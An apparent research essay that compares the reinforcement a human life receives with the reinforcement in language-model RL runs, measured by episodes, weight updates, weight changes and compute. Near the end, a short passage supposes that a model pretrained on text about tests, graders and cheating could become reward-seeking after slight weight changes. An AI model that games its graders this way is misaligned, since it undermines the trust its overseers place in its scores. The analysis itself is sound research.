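Even an exact number of steps would not settle which episodes to count as part of a model's training. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, for science and mathematics, for programming and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. Engineers sometimes restarted a specialist by returning to an earlier model and training it to imitate successful answers from the previous run. About a million such answers were enough to recover the lost performance. The engineers combined the specialists by the same kind of imitation, then gave the result a final, lighter round of reinforcement learning. The finished model therefore learned from most of the scored episodes only indirectly, by imitating successful answers. Counting every specialist's episodes would overstate how often reward directly changed its weights. But imitating only successful answers still selects behaviour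 for reward, so counting only the final round would leave out most of the selection.

Khatri and colleagues report a run of 7,400 steps on an eight-billion-parameter model, but its batch size is uncertain. Their standard batch contained 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 questions. They give the batch size of their largest run as "2048 prompts". Taken literally, with 16 answers per prompt, that would mean 32,768 answers per step and 242 million in all. But elsewhere they describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size, which fits 2,048 answers much better. On that reading, the total was about 15 million.

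Smaller runs are often easier to count:

- *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes five stages of reinforcement learning on a small language model, with 128 questions per step and 16 answers to each. One stage, a warm-up on mathematics and puzzles, lasted 232 steps. Another, on automatically generated problems whose difficulty adjusts to the model, lasted 400.
- In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), researchers trained models to decide when to use tools, such as a search engine. They generated 1,280 attempts per step for 500 steps and give the total themselves, 640,000.
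- *Long-MDR* (2026) covers an agent that researches questions using both text and images. It made 512 attempts per step for only 25 steps.

In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.

| Run | Steps | Episodes per step | Total episodes | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | "Many thousands" | 7,040 to 12,000 | 7 to 12 million per 1,000 steps | Limit raised from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens |
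| Khatri and colleagues, largest run | 7,400 | Probably about 2,048 | 15 million | Usual limit of about 14,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | Limit of 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| ZAYA1-8B, two of five stages | 632 | 2,048 | 1.3 million | Median of 17,600 tokens in the warm-up |
| DeepSeek-R1, last stage | 1,700 | 512, if unchanged | 870,000 | Probably the same 32,768-token limit as its first stage |
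| *Knowing When to Ask* | 500 | 1,280 | 640,000 | Several segments |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 460 | 1,024 | 471,000 | Median rose from 521 to 3,917 tokens |
| *Long-MDR* | 25 | 512 | 12,800 | Demonstrations averaged 25 rounds of gathering evidence |

The totals range from thousands to tens of millions. Most are below the 8.9 million remarks in a lifetime at the working-class toddler's rate, and several are below one million. On these figures, training runs don't generally contain far more judged outcomes than a human life. But most of these totals come from research runs or small models, while the argument from intensity mainly concerns the strongest systems that companies train.

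The amount of behaviour in an episode also varies, even within one run. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the median answer became more than seven times as long during a single run. DeepSeek's plot of R1-Zero's average answer length rises throughout training, with a jump when the researchers doubled the length limit at step 8,200. Limits are still a poor guide to typical length, because an answer can stop well short of its limit.

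### Estimating a run from its computing budget

Companies that keep their models' weights private generally don't publish steps and batch sizes for their leading models. In some cases, not even the company may have a single figure, because a model can pass through many runs, restarts and rounds of imitation like Microsoft AI's. An outsider can still estimate the number of episodes from the arithmetic the run could afford:

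E = C / (8 × N × L)

Here E is the number of episodes, C is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used for reinforcement learning, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and L is the number of tokens per episode.

The 8 is an approximation that comes from counting operations for one token:

1. To write a token, the model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. This costs 2N operations.
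2. To learn from the token, the model first processes it again, which costs another 2N.
3. The training software then works backwards through the network. It calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs and how it depends on each layer's weights. Each calculation costs about 2N, for a total of 4N.

The cost is therefore 2N for writing and 6N for training, or 8N per token. An episode of L tokens costs 8NL.

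N is often much smaller than the model's total number of parameters. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so using the larger number for N would make the estimate 18 times too low.

Suppose, for example, that C is 10²⁶ FLOP and N is 100 billion. How much computation leading models actually receive is a separate question. An episode of 30,000 tokens, such as a long answer to a mathematics problem, takes 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so C is enough for about 4 billion episodes, or about 780 times R1-Zero's total. If episodes are a million tokens long, which an agent might use on a long programming task, C is enough for 125 million, or about 23 times R1-Zero's total.

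The assumed budget covers about 125 trillion tokens in either case, and L only determines how many tokens share a score. As companies move from short questions to long tasks, the same amount of computation therefore produces fewer scored outcomes. If tasks became ten times as long, a run could use ten times as much computation without containing any more episodes.

The formula leaves out some computation that would lower the estimate. *What Broke & Why* includes a pass through a reference model, a copy that the algorithm uses to measure how far the policy has moved. If the copy is the same size as the policy, this adds 2N and raises the factor from 8 to 10. In *Knowing When to Ask*, the researchers trained on each batch of attempts four times, which would raise the factor from 8 to 26 (2 for writing and 24 for training). The second network they used to predict scores would raise it further.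 The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so the estimate for million-token episodes is probably too high.

An agent that uses tools reads their output as well as writing its own text, so L should include both. Reprocessing the whole history after every tool call would sharply increase the computation needed, but developers can store the earlier calculations and reuse them. Microsoft AI could reuse stored results 97–98% of the time in its production runs.

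For a fixed amount of compute, discarding uniform groups increases the number of answers the model generates but reduces the number it learns from. If half the answers are discarded before training, the average compute per token falls from 8N to 5N. In the 30,000-token example, the model would generate 6.7 billion answers and learn from 3.3 billion.

Estimates of C based on hardware can also be too high. In its largest reinforcement-learning job, Microsoft AI used 4,096 chips to generate answers and 768 to train on them, although generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on it. Generating one token at a time leaves much of a chip's capacity idle, so multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed would overestimate the arithmetic actually done and therefore the number of episodes.

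None of these corrections would reduce 4 billion episodes to the few million in R1-Zero's run. If the assumed budget is roughly right for a leading model, it receives tens to a thousand or more times as many judged outcomes as a person. On this measure, premise 2 of the argument from intensity would hold for the largest runs, though it fails for many of the documented ones.

### Game-playing systems

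Large totals predate language models. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, played 4.9 million games in three days. A larger version played 29 million in 40 days. In 2019 the company said that the agents in AlphaStar, its system for the video game *StarCraft II*, had each accumulated up to 200 years of play. If a match lasts 15 minutes, 200 years is about 7 million matches.

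OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five, its system for the team game *Dota 2*, played the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months. At 45 minutes a match, this comes to around 530 million matches, 100 times R1-Zero's total. OpenAI also rewarded events during a match, such as collecting gold, so there were more rewards than matches.

All these episodes came from a single game. If varied training matters as much as the toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests, 530 million matches of *Dota 2* could be less likely to produce a reward-seeker than far fewer episodes spread across mathematics, programming and conversation.

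### Episode, scored step or token

So far, each episode has counted as one event. This suits R1-Zero, because each answer received one total reward, which determined one advantage. It also suits MAI-Thinking-1's longer tasks. An agent that repairs a program may read files, edit them and run tests over many turns, but Microsoft AI scored the attempt as a whole and gave every token in it the same credit. A useful edit in the middle of a failed attempt became less likely along with the rest of the attempt.

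Other training methods divide an episode into segments. In *Knowing When to Ask*, a second network, the critic, predicts at each segment boundary how well the episode will turn out, and the algorithm calculates a separate advantage for each segment. If the critic's estimate rises after a well-chosen search, the algorithm can reinforce that search before anyone knows the final answer. Each segment counts as a reinforcement event because it has its own prediction error. Assuming an illustrative average of four segments per episode, the 640,000 episodes would contain about 2.6 million events.

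Taken further, this approach makes every token an event. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, typically uses a critic that predicts the eventual reward from each position in the text, so each token has its own advantage. GRPO has no critic and applies the advantage of the whole answer to every token in it. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, which is an assumption, the run contained 53 billion tokens. One could reasonably count 53 billion events with PPO and 5.3 million with GRPO, even if the questions, answers and marks were identical.

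DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. Similar scores on similar problems therefore produced similar skill, even though the number of prediction errors would differ by a factor of thousands. This is only one comparison on one kind of task, and it measured skill, not motivation, but it gives some reason to doubt that dividing the same outcome among more tokens makes training proportionately stronger.

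One could also count a larger unit than the episode as the event. GRPO scores each answer only relative to the other 15 in its group, and the group's advantages always add up to zero, so a right answer has no effect unless another answer scores lower. On this view, the event is the comparison of all 16 answers, and R1-Zero's training run had one event each time a question was presented.

| What counts as an event in R1-Zero's run | Total |
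|---|---|
| A question, with its 16 answers compared | 333,000 |
| An answer in a group with unequal scores, if half the groups are like this | 2.7 million |
| An answer | 5.3 million |
| A token, if answers average 10,000 tokens | 53 billion |

The largest total is 160,000 times the smallest, a spread similar to that between memorable successes and dopamine transients in a human life. Someone could therefore make either learner look far more heavily reinforced by choosing a small unit for one and a large unit for the other. R1-Zero's 5.3 million marked answers are best compared with the few million remarks and results that a person receives from other people. A model trained with a critic also has internal prediction errors, which are closer counterparts to the 100 million to 4 billion dopamine transients.

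## Whose weights are updated more often?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers but changed its weights only 10,400 times, because each update pooled 512 answers. A brain seems to adjust its synapses, the connections between neurons, after single experiences, which is how one bad oyster can put a person off oysters for years. It has no known way to wait for 512 outcomes and average them.

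If every reinforcement event in a human life causes its own update, a person has more updates than R1-Zero on even the lowest estimate. One memorable success or failure a day gives 29,000 updates in 80 years, nearly three times R1-Zero's total. The dopamine rates from rodents give 95 million to 4.2 billion updates, or about 9,000 to 400,000 times R1-Zero's total.

Much larger runs narrow this gap but probably don't close it. The hypothetical run of 4 billion episodes would make between 330,000 and 570,000 updates if it pooled 7,040 to 12,000 answers for each one, as Microsoft AI did. That is more than a person would make in a lifetime at one update a day, but less than the few million remarks and results that a person receives from other people. So a run with a thousand times as many judged outcomes as a life could still make fewer updates. On this measure, premise 2 of the argument from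 intensity, that a life supplies much less optimization than a run, looks false.

### How a synapse learns from reward

A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The strength of a synapse determines how much one neuron affects the next, much as a weight does in an artificial network. In the simplest learning rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. This happens whether the behavior succeeds or fails, so theorists added a third factor, a chemical signal that depends on the outcome. In the striatum, this signal is mainly dopamine.

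Reward usually comes after the activity that earned it, so a synapse needs some record of having been active. Theorists call this record an *eligibility trace*. It is a temporary chemical state that fades within seconds. A basic three-factor rule has two parts:

de/dt = −e/τ + (sender's activity × receiver's activity)

dw/dt = η × δ × e

In the first line, joint activity builds up the trace *e*, which then decays at a speed set by τ. In the second, the strength *w* changes in proportion to the trace, the dopamine signal δ and a learning rate η. If τ is one second (an illustrative value), 61% of the trace remains when a burst of dopamine arrives half a second after the activity, 14% when it arrives after two seconds, and less than 1% when it arrives after five.

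The rule resembles the formula in the addition example. The trace, like ∇ log π, marks what the learner has just done, and dopamine, like the advantage, supplies the multiplier. But training software can store hundreds of complete answers and score them all before updating the weights, while a synapse has to change before its trace fades.

Sho Yagishita and colleagues found such a time limit in slices of mouse striatum in 2014. They activated individual synapses and released dopamine after various delays. The receiving side of the synapse grew only if dopamine arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds later. They paired the two signals repeatedly, so the experiment doesn't show that one pairing is enough. The nausea from the oyster comes hours after the meal, too late for a trace that lasts a few seconds, so the brain must have other ways of linking food to illness.

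### Why the brain has no steps to count

A burst of dopamine reaches many synapses at once, and each has a trace of a different age, so some change a lot and most hardly change. Over the following hours, some synapses make new proteins that stabilise the change, a process called consolidation, while others drift back towards their earlier strength. One reward could therefore count as one update, as thousands of changes to separate synapses, or as a series of updates spread over a day.

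The equations above describe continuous change, so they have no steps either. A programmer who simulated them for 1.7 billion waking seconds would have to choose a time step. For the same brain and life, one-millisecond steps would give 1.7 trillion updates and ten-millisecond steps would give 170 billion.

Counting changes to individual connections avoids this problem. R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so 10,400 updates made at most 7 × 10¹⁵ individual changes. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would match that if each synapse changed 70 times in a lifetime on average, and a brain with 10¹⁵ would need only seven changes per synapse. The true average is unknown, but it could easily be higher. However, most synapses lie outside the striatum, and many of their changes have nothing to do with reward. Synapses grow and shrink even when an animal is learning nothing in particular.

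### One batch or sixteen

A training run does have discrete updates, but engineers partly choose how many. To speed up training, DeepSeek's researchers made 16 updates from each round of R1-Zero's answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. If they had used all 8,192 answers in each round for a single update, R1-Zero would have had 650 updates instead of 10,400 from the same number of answers.

Whether it would have learned as much depends on the size of the updates. In plain gradient descent, 16 small steps move the weights by

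η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₆)

where each *g* is the direction calculated from one batch and η is the learning rate. If the weights move so little that these directions would hardly change along the way, a single step in the average direction, with a learning rate 16 times as high, ends in nearly the same place.

Most language-model training uses Adam, an algorithm that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. With small batches, that size is mostly noise. Averaging 16 times as many answers cuts the noise to a quarter, so the useful part of a step becomes four times as large after the division. The *square-root rule* also multiplies the learning rate by four, the square root of 16, which makes the useful movement 16 times as large. In a pooled version of R1-Zero's run, the learning rate would rise from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

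Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, ran a small experiment close to this example. They trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 98,304 answers, in rounds of 512. Some runs made eight updates from each round, for a total of 1,536, and others made one, for a total of 192. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the runs with more updates reached a final accuracy of 25%, against 19% for those with fewer. At five times that rate, one update per round gave 27%, while one of the two runs with eight updates per round finished at 23% and the other collapsed to 5%. An eighth as many updates could therefore train the model at least as well, provided each update was larger.

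### Critical batch size

Pooling stops paying off at some point. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of which direction would improve the model, but once the estimate is good, further answers add little. The *critical batch size* marks roughly where this happens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

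K = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

K is the number of updates needed to reach a given level of skill, B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, and K_min is the smallest number of updates that could be enough. Suppose K_min is 15 and B_crit is 8,000. Batches of 500 answers then need 255 updates and 127,500 answers. Batches of 8,000 need 30 updates and 240,000 answers. Batches of 80,000 need 16 or 17 updates and about 1.3 million answers.

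Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent tested this on a language model with 30 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate by the square-root rule and trained the model until it solved 77% of the problems from two recent years of an American mathematics competition.

| Answers per update | Updates to reach 77% | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 |
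| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 |

The researchers tested the model only at intervals, which partly explains why four of the totals are identical. Even so, the number of updates fell from 200 to 15 while the number of answers barely changed. Beyond 8,192 answers per update, the model needed 60% more answers in total. These results depended on adjusting the learning rate. When the researchers doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without the adjustment, the model needed 100 updates instead of the 60 it needed with it, and therefore 67% more answers.

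The efficient range in this experiment, 512 to 8,192, runs exactly from R1-Zero's real batch size to its pooled one, so R1-Zero might have learned about as much from 650 updates as from 10,400. This is only a guess, because R1-Zero is a much larger model and trained on 43 times as many answers. The critical batch size also depends on how training proceeds. Li, Quan and colleagues made eight updates from each round and found that as they raised the learning rate tenfold, the critical batch size fell from about 9,000 answers per round to about 2,000. They attribute this to curvature, which means that the best direction changes as the weights move, so a long step overshoots more than several short ones.

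The number of updates also does not predict when training breaks down. In some runs, Li, Quan and colleagues removed a safeguard that limits how far one round of answers can shift the model's word choices. The model then broke down after 56 to 80 updates with 4,096 answers per round, and after 648 updates with 512. In both cases, it had produced 30,000 to 50,000 answers by then.

Pretraining gives a similar result. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training a small model on 10.4 billion tokens in batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The largest batches reduced the number of updates from about 40,000 to about 5,000, yet the best achievable error stayed almost the same.

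A person who learns from each outcome as it happens is at the small-batch end of this range. One outcome is a noisy guide to what works in general, so each update has to be small to avoid overwriting earlier learning. Millions of such updates could add up to no more than a few thousand updates that each pool many outcomes. The brain doesn't use Adam, and no one has measured anything like its critical batch size, but the argument depends only on the fact that many small steps can equal a few large ones.

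Within the efficient range of batch sizes, the number of scored answers predicts a model's progress much better than the number of updates, so reinforcement events are the better basis for comparison. Above that range, even the number of events exaggerates how much training took place. This could matter for the largest runs, since Microsoft AI's batches of up to 12,000 answers are near the size at which training the Tencent model began to waste answers. However, more complicated tasks usually have a higher critical batch size.

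### How far do the weights move?

The distance the weights move might be a better measure than the number of steps. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training with reinforcement learning and related methods that learn from preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, to within 0.00001. In R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged, and about 94 billion weights changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, left 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

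The researchers then repeated the training of two models with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The new models matched or outperformed the originals on every test. One scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% when all its weights were free to change.

The number of updates doesn't predict the share of weights that change, at least across different models. R1-Zero had more than 20 times as many updates as a seven-billion-parameter model in the study, but a smaller share of its weights changed (14% against 23%). Within a single run, however, the share grows as updates accumulate. Mukherjee and colleagues saw it level off at about 20% in the seven-billion-parameter model, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found continued growth in models with one and four billion parameters.

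Rounding accounts for much of the apparent lack of change in the weights. Most models store their weights in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that a fixed cutoff such as 0.00001 is an unreliable test of whether a weight has changed, because the gaps between the numbers bfloat16 can represent grow with the size of the number. Using a relative cutoff, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged weights began to change.

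Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights seemed not to change in any one update, although the algorithm had calculated a change for about 99% of all weights. A bfloat16 weight shows a change only if it moves by more than about 1/256 of its size. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, while a typical update at R1-Zero's learning rate is about 0.000003, so the rounded value would change only after about 26 updates in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small movements accumulate.

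Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The runs changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. The researchers conclude that the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning towards certain weights, and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

The weight changes are small in all these measurements. *What Broke & Why* reports a total change of about 0.1% of the size of the main weight matrices in a model with 14 billion parameters. No single weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights around it.

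### Changes along a single direction

A change to many weights can still be simple to describe. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. If each row and each column has one number, and each entry changes by its row's number times its column's number, then 8,000 numbers describe the whole change. Mathematicians call this a *rank-1* change. The rank of any other change is the smallest number of rank-1 changes that add up to it, which for this matrix is at most 4,000.

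Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight changes from reinforcement learning had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. But *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the strongest rank-1 part of each change alone reproduced nearly all the improvement in mathematics. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* similarly reports that, in reinforcement learning, training only a small low-rank addition to the weights works as well as training all of them.

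Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further, using reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a model with about eight billion parameters. Each number shifts many weights in a fixed pattern. The model reached 91% on school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

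These findings are compatible because rank counts every pattern, however faint. A change can have full rank even if one pattern produces most of the useful effect and thousands of others contribute almost nothing. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) separates these two cases, and *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) argues that researchers should compare real changes with random ones of the same size before interpreting rank. The rank-1 result may not hold everywhere. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), low-rank matrices poorly capture changes in how a layer handles its inputs.

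### Why small changes in weights can transform behaviour

R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a run that left 86% of its weights looking the same. Small changes to weights can have a large effect when they push a model's output in the same direction. Suppose an artificial neuron adds up 10,000 inputs, each either +1 or −1, with weights of about 0.02 whose signs are random. The terms mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 2 in either direction. If training moves every weight by 0.0002, or 1%, so that all the changes push the total the same way for a particular input, the total shifts by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. That can double the neuron's output or reduce it to zero. Random changes of the same size would shift the total by only about 0.02. A large model also has dozens of layers, and the effects can build up from one to the next.

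Small effects build up again as the model writes. If a long answer contains 20 points at which a mistake would ruin it, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves 12% of problems. If training raises that rate to 98%, it solves 67%.

Pretraining also gives a model many abilities that it seldom uses. A new prompt can bring out some of them without changing any weights, and a small change in the weights can make the model use such an ability habitually. Reward-seeking might work the same way. A model pretrained on text about tests, graders and cheating already has much of the knowledge it would need, so a slight change in its weights might be enough to make it act on that knowledge. Reinforcement learning could therefore change a model's aims even if it barely changes the weights.

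## Which learner uses more computation?

A training run can use much less computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, or much more. A commonly used estimate is that a computer would need roughly 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) to match what a human brain does in 32 years. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably used between a hundredth and an eighth of that. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 times the human figure.

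The human figure is the least certain of the three, and could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

### How much arithmetic would replace a brain?

Neurons don't add and multiply numbers as a computer chip does, so nobody can count a brain's operations directly. In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how many operations per second would be enough for a computer, with the right software, to do every mental task a brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

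The method he relied on most imitates the signals between neurons. A signal crosses a synapse each time the sending neuron fires. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith assumes an average of only 0.1 to 1, largely because firing uses so much energy. By one estimate he cites, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The number of signals is then

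10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second

If a signal only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, a computer can imitate it with one addition. Real synapses may do more, so Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 operations per signal, or 10¹⁷ per second.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A simple formula by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ per second for the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents in a neuron more closely, would take about 10¹⁷ per second. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain's abilities probably doesn't require that much detail.

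Another method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes a billion calculations a second, which he scaled up to 10¹⁴ a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the rest of the brain may not resemble the retina.

The laws of physics set a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can't perform more than about 10²² irreversible operations a second. The fourth method compares communication between neurons with communication inside computers. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith had not checked that work.

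He concluded that a figure between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is plausible, that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but no one had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

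Beniaguev and colleagues found that they needed a seven-layer artificial network to reproduce the output of a single simulated neuron from the cortex. Carlsmith calculated that doing this for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, two million times his central figure. He doesn't treat the result as strong evidence for the higher figure, partly because a smaller network might work as well. Predicting a system can also take more computation than the system itself performs, as when meteorologists use supercomputers to forecast hurricanes.

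Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to match what the brain does, which he distinguishes from the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks it takes to bridge a river by studying an old bridge. If the old bridge is brick, its bricks are clearly enough, though a better design might use fewer, but if it is steel, it isn't even clear what its equivalent in bricks would mean. Comparing a brain with a training run therefore means comparing an estimate of what would be enough with the arithmetic that chips actually performed.

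### The lifetime anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated a person's lifetime computation by multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, her guess at how long an intelligent person takes to grow from infancy to peak productivity. The result is 10²⁴ FLOP, which she called the lifetime anchor. Multiplying Carlsmith's whole range by the same billion seconds gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

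| Operations per second | Total in 32 years | Total in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

These totals include sleep. Counting only the waking hours of an 80-year life would reduce the central figure from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁴. The length of the life affects the total far less than the rate does, because the rate ranges over a factor of ten thousand.

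Cotra was trying to forecast when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. One hypothesis she considered is that this would take about as much computation as growing up. She doubted it, and even when she assumed that the lifetime was the right starting point, she put the requirement about a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. By 2020, models already needed far more data than a person does. She reckoned that the text used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 would take about 100 lifetimes to read. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which a model has to acquire. (Whether to add evolution's computation to the human total is a separate question.)

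Her doubts are about how much ability a company can get from a given amount of computation. They don't weaken the estimate of 10²⁴ for the computation needed to run a brain for 32 years.

### How much computation did R1-Zero use?

The formula that converted a computing budget into episodes also works in reverse. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers and used 37 billion parameters per token. The missing quantity is the average length of an answer, which DeepSeek plotted but did not print. *DeepSeek-R1* does give lengths for the worked answers that the researchers later used to train the finished R1 model. These averaged 6,094 tokens in mathematics and 7,436 in programming. The researchers had kept only correct answers and removed messy ones, so R1-Zero's own answers may have been longer. At 10,000 tokens each, the total is

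8 × 37 billion × 10,000 × 5.3 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

This is about a sixtieth of the lifetime anchor. It would be a little under 10²² FLOP at 6,000 tokens, and about 6 × 10²² FLOP if every answer had run to its length limit.

The chips' running time provides a check. The run used 512 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. To convert this into operations, we need to know how fast such chips work in practice. DeepSeek's training of DeepSeek-V3, whose base version was the starting point for R1-Zero, gives a guide. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training.

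Pretraining uses text that already exists, so it needs only the 6N operations per token for learning and none for writing:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this by the chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, or a third of its maximum speed at 16-bit precision. If R1-Zero's chips had run at this speed, they would have performed 1.2 × 10²³ operations, nearly eight times the estimate based on the number of answers.

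The gap is in the expected direction, because chips work less efficiently when generating answers, may sit idle while the longest answers finish, and do some arithmetic that the formula leaves out. The true total is therefore probably between 10²² and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Even at maximum speed for all 198 hours, the chips could have performed only about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, or twice that at 8-bit precision, and both limits are below 10²⁴.

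R1-Zero's pretraining took around 200 times as much computation as its reinforcement learning, by the estimate from answers. Thirty-two years of human life involve some 60 times as much computation as the reinforcement learning alone, but about a third as much as the pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

### Larger runs

Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 covers pretraining and reinforcement learning together. xAI's launch chart showed the two stages using about the same amount of computation. An even split would put reinforcement learning at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 250 times the lifetime anchor and equal to 80 years at the top of Carlsmith's range. The real figure could be several times lower if the chart showed chip time, because reinforcement learning tends to perform fewer operations per chip-hour.

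Developers of the strongest closed models generally don't publish how much computation they used, let alone what share went to reinforcement learning. Without that share, an outside estimate of the total barely narrows the amount used for reinforcement learning. In a hypothetical run of 10²⁷ FLOP, R1-Zero's share of about 0.5% would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five lifetimes, while an even split would give reinforcement learning 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes.

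| Learner | FLOP | Compared with the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 10²² to 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.01 to 0.12 times |
| AlphaStar | 10²³ | 0.1 times |
| A person, first 32 years | 10²⁴ (range 10²² to 10²⁶) | 1 (range 0.01 to 100) |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 times |
| Grok 4, reinforcement learning, if half the total | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 250 times |
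| Grok 4, all training | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |

The figure for AlphaStar, the *StarCraft II* system, comes from Cotra. AlphaStar's networks were so much smaller than a human brain that centuries of play required less computation than the brain performs during childhood.

Measured by computation, premise 2 of the argument from intensity, that a life supplies much less optimization than a training run, is therefore true for a run like Grok 4's across nearly all of Carlsmith's range. It is probably false for R1-Zero. If the brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP per second, a 32-year life uses about as much computation as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and at any higher rate the life uses more.

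### What share of the computation is learning from reward?

A brain's 10²⁴ operations cover everything it does, including seeing, walking, remembering and talking. A surgeon's thousandth routine surgery adds as much to this total as the first, though the surgeon learns much less from it.

One could try to separate the computation used for learning from that used for acting. Carlsmith counts learning separately, and notes that simple rules for changing a synapse take perhaps three to five operations per change. If every signal triggered such a change, learning would take several times as much computation as passing the signals on. But many lasting changes are much rarer than signals. In adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Simulating the growth of a new spine could take a lot of computation and still add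 little to the total. Learning could therefore account for most of the brain's computation or a small part of it.

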